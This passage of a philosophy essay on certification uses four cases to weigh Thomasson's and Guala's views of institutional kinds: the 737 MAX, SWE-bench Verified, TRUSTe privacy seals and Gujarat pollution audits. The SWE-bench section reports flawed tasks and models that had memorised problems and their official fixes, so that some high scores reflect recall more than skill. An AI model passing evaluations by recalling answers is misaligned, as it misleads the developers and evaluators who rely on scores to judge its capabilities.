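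Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, called this "mind-boggling", as WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane crashes* reports. The committee argued that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed" if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in less than five months, not that the aircraft had secretly failed the FAA's conditions. If Boeing and the FAA were right about compliance, this was an error about the rule, because the MAX met the conditions and was still unsafe.

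The committee's inference is reasonable, but the crash of a certified aircraft would not be enough to support it on its own. Under any rule that tolerates some risk, a compliant aircraft can occasionally crash through bad luck. Two crashes in what the committee called "strikingly similar circumstances", both traceable to the design, are much harder to attribute to luck.

The FAA may have been wrong about the instance as well as the rule. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" among the committee's five main factors. If Boeing withheld facts that the regulations required it to disclose, the aircraft may have missed one of the conditions for certification. The committee's staff also concluded that MCAS did not meet Boeing's own design requirements, but those are not necessarily among the regulator's conditions.

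Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. By September 2020 they were preparing to certify it for a return to service, according to Business Traveler USA's *Congressional Report on 737 MAX Mismanagement Released* (2020). DeFazio and Larsen (2020) then urged the FAA to disclose the design changes, any new emergency procedures for pilots and the data behind any decision to let the aircraft fly. Regulators stopped the flights without anyone having to declare that the 2017 certification had never taken place. The committee also wanted to repair the rules.

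### Problems labelled "Verified"

AI developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Each task in SWE-bench gives a model real software and a description of a fault or missing feature. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct. Many of the original tasks were unfair because the description was vague or the tests rejected good solutions.

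OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove faulty problems from the SWE-bench coding benchmark. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had 93 software developers review 1,699 problems, with three developers judging each one. They discarded a problem if any of its three reviewers reported a severe fault. This rule and other checks removed 68.3% of the problems. From the rest they chose 500, which they announced as "verified to be non-problematic". They had certified a test rather than a model, but OpenAI used scores on the test, along with other evidence, to track whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous.

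*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI selected 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In 26, they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults. One problem was to make a program take account of certain notes in the code. Its tests required a new function called "get_annotation", but the description didn't give that name, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

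OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model had trouble with them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. But the 82 alone make up 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could solve any of them honestly, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Epoch AI, a research institute, had earlier been confident that only 5 to 10% of the problems were flawed, mainly because three people had reviewed each one. Epoch's researchers knew what "Verified" meant but still inferred too much from it.

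OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce details of certain problems or their official fixes. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention, and placed it in roughly the right version of the software. Some high scores may therefore reflect memory more than skill. The creators had already thought of this problem, since OpenAI warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

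The reviewers' oversights were errors about either the instance or the rule, depending on what "Verified" required. If it required only that three reviewers made no severe complaint, all 500 problems were verified, and the error was to think that verified problems are fair. If it required that a problem have no severe faults, the reviewers misjudged dozens of instances, much as the reviewer misjudged request 612. OpenAI's announcement fits either reading. The memorised answers more clearly show an error about the rule, because even a well-written problem with fair tests is a poor measure of a model's skill if the model remembers the solution.

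OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed", but the benchmark's own website, SWE-bench, still describes the 500 problems as human-validated and suitable for "reliable evaluation". NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later found serious faults in SWE-bench Pro also, in about 30% of its 731 public tasks.

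### Seals on untrustworthy websites

People study PIP, the MAX and SWE-bench Verified because something went wrong, so these cases can't show how often certificates mislead. Measuring that requires comparing certified things with uncertified ones. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, did this for about half a million popular websites, some of which displayed a privacy certification seal from TRUSTe or BBBOnLine.

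To find out which sites deserved trust, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. Its software entered a different email address in each site's registration form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

| Seal | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
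| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were thus more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman derives from Bayes' rule the condition under which a seal should make a user more confident in a site:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

By his figures, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a user who knew only that a site had the seal should have trusted the site slightly less.

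The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman allowed for a site's traffic and type, and when he looked only at sites with registration forms or downloads. This makes it less likely that the difference arose only because complicated commercial sites both seek seals and fail automated tests more often. BBBOnLine, which examined its applicants more closely, appeared to do better, but that result rested on only three untrustworthy sites and could be chance. Among the more complex sites, the estimate was in the opposite direction, and it was not significant either.

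Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. A site that users have reason to distrust can gain a lot from a seal, and if the certifier hardly checks, the site will get one. TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants said about themselves and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none of them required a member to change anything. Edelman also traced old membership lists. Of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998, none was untrustworthy, but by January 2006 the share was 3.4% of 1,554. (He judged the sites on these lists by their current behaviour, so the trend is only as good as his assumption that sites don't change.)

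Users who took the seal as a general sign of good conduct were mistaken about the rule for awarding it. TRUSTe's requirements didn't limit how many emails a site could send or what its downloads could contain. One certified site passed on an address that then received 485 emails a week.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of Edelman's study, saying that it held sites to strict privacy standards, that about 12% of applicants failed, and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't answer Edelman, because TRUSTe was defending the claim that certified sites met its conditions, while he was measuring what those sites did to their visitors. The scheme continued, and Edelman reports that hundreds of firms renewed their certificates year after year.

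### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed an audit scheme. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required certain polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. The researchers worked with the state's regulator for two years and randomly assigned 473 plants, 240 to the existing system and 233 to a reformed one.

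Under the reform, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. Towards the end, the engineers also took measurements at some plants still under the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, a form of air pollution, and that most of these were just below it. In the engineers' measurements, 59% of plants were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

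The reform cut such false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully at the reformed plants, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms. Those plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest seem to have made most of the reduction. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

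No one doubted where the legal limit was, so anyone who believed a false reading was wrong about the particular plant. But few of the people involved seem to have believed the readings. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers beforehand that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator reviewed them mostly as a formality. The prices also suggest this. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. The scheme still survived a court challenge from industry, which complained that the regulator wasn't following up the reports.

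Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argues in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing often works as a ritual that produces comfort more than knowledge. Auditors mostly examine the systems an organisation uses to check its own work and seldom examine the work directly, so an organisation can do well in an audit by keeping those systems in good order, even if its work is poor. When an audit fails to detect a disaster, Power adds, people usually demand more auditing and rarely ask whether auditing can give them what they want.

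Power's account fits the MHRA, which took comfort from TÜV while PIP was deceiving both, and users who relied on TRUSTe's seal. It fits Gujarat less well, because the regulator there seems to have gained neither knowledge nor comfort. The reports mainly let plants meet a legal requirement and avoid closure. Power also doesn't measure how often comfort is misplaced, so comparisons like Edelman's are needed too.

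### Whether the cases favour Guala or Thomasson

A functionalist could say that internet users were wrong about what TRUSTe's seal *was*, because they took it for a sign of good conduct when in practice it was a device for winning visitors' confidence. Thomasson could reply that users knew the seal was a mark for sites that met TRUSTe's conditions, and were wrong only about its effects. Edelman's figures are compatible with both descriptions.

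A counterexample to Thomasson would be something that met the conditions a group accepted as sufficient for a status but still lacked the status. None of these cases is one. PIP's implants had the wrong gel, so they didn't meet the conditions. The MAX met its conditions, according to the FAA, and was certified. Edelman's 50 untrustworthy sites did have TRUSTe's seal.

But this supports Thomasson only weakly. Whenever a certified product does harm, she can say either that it missed a condition or that the status never guaranteed safety, so no accident could count against her. We should expect this if EP1 is true by the nature of institutional kinds, but it also means that a list of accidents can't confirm EP1.

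Gujarat is the functionalists' best example. The official rule required three visits a year and real measurements, but in practice a report with acceptable numbers was often enough. In Haslanger's terms, the manifest concept of an audit differed from the operative one. One could reasonably say that many plants were buying permission to operate, whatever they called the document. But the plants, the auditors and the regulator all knew the audits were unreliable, so this function was hardly hidden from them.

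Adverse selection at TRUSTe is a better candidate for a hidden feature, since most users presumably did not know that the seal attracted worse sites than average. But like Gresham's law, it looks like an effect of the institution rather than part of its nature, because the seal would have been the same if only honest sites had applied for it.

The cases do count against a cruder functionalism, on which a certificate is whatever successfully picks out trustworthy things. On that view, TRUSTe's seal was not a certificate, so nobody could correctly have called it a bad one. Guala isn't committed to this view, because he asks what keeps people following a rule, and TRUSTe's members had an obvious motive to do so if the seal brought them visitors.

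### Schemes that do track the property

A defender of certification could fairly object that these cases all involve bad schemes, and that a well-designed scheme does track the property it certifies. The Gujarat reform made auditors' reports much more accurate, and a regulator who knew the results would have good reason to rely on the reformed audits. Nothing in the record suggests that certificates are usually wrong.

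But the experiment also indicates that the accuracy came from the way the researchers chose, paid and checked the auditors. Compliance meant the same thing for both groups of plants, which faced the same legal limits and filed their audits with the same regulator. Some of the same firms audited both groups, yet the reports differed greatly in accuracy. Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, they can't say how much each contributed, but the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants jumped when payment for accuracy began, which suggests that the money mattered. People can put such arrangements in place by accepting them, but they may be wrong about whether the arrangements work.

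Better schemes also have limits. BBBOnLine's closer scrutiny left it with a backlog of applicants. It had issued only 631 privacy seals when Edelman wrote, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. In Gujarat, even the reformed auditors reported 39% of their particulate readings just below the legal limit, while the engineers found only 14% there. The researchers knew this only because they had paid the engineers to go back and measure, since an invented reading looked the same as a real one on the standard form.
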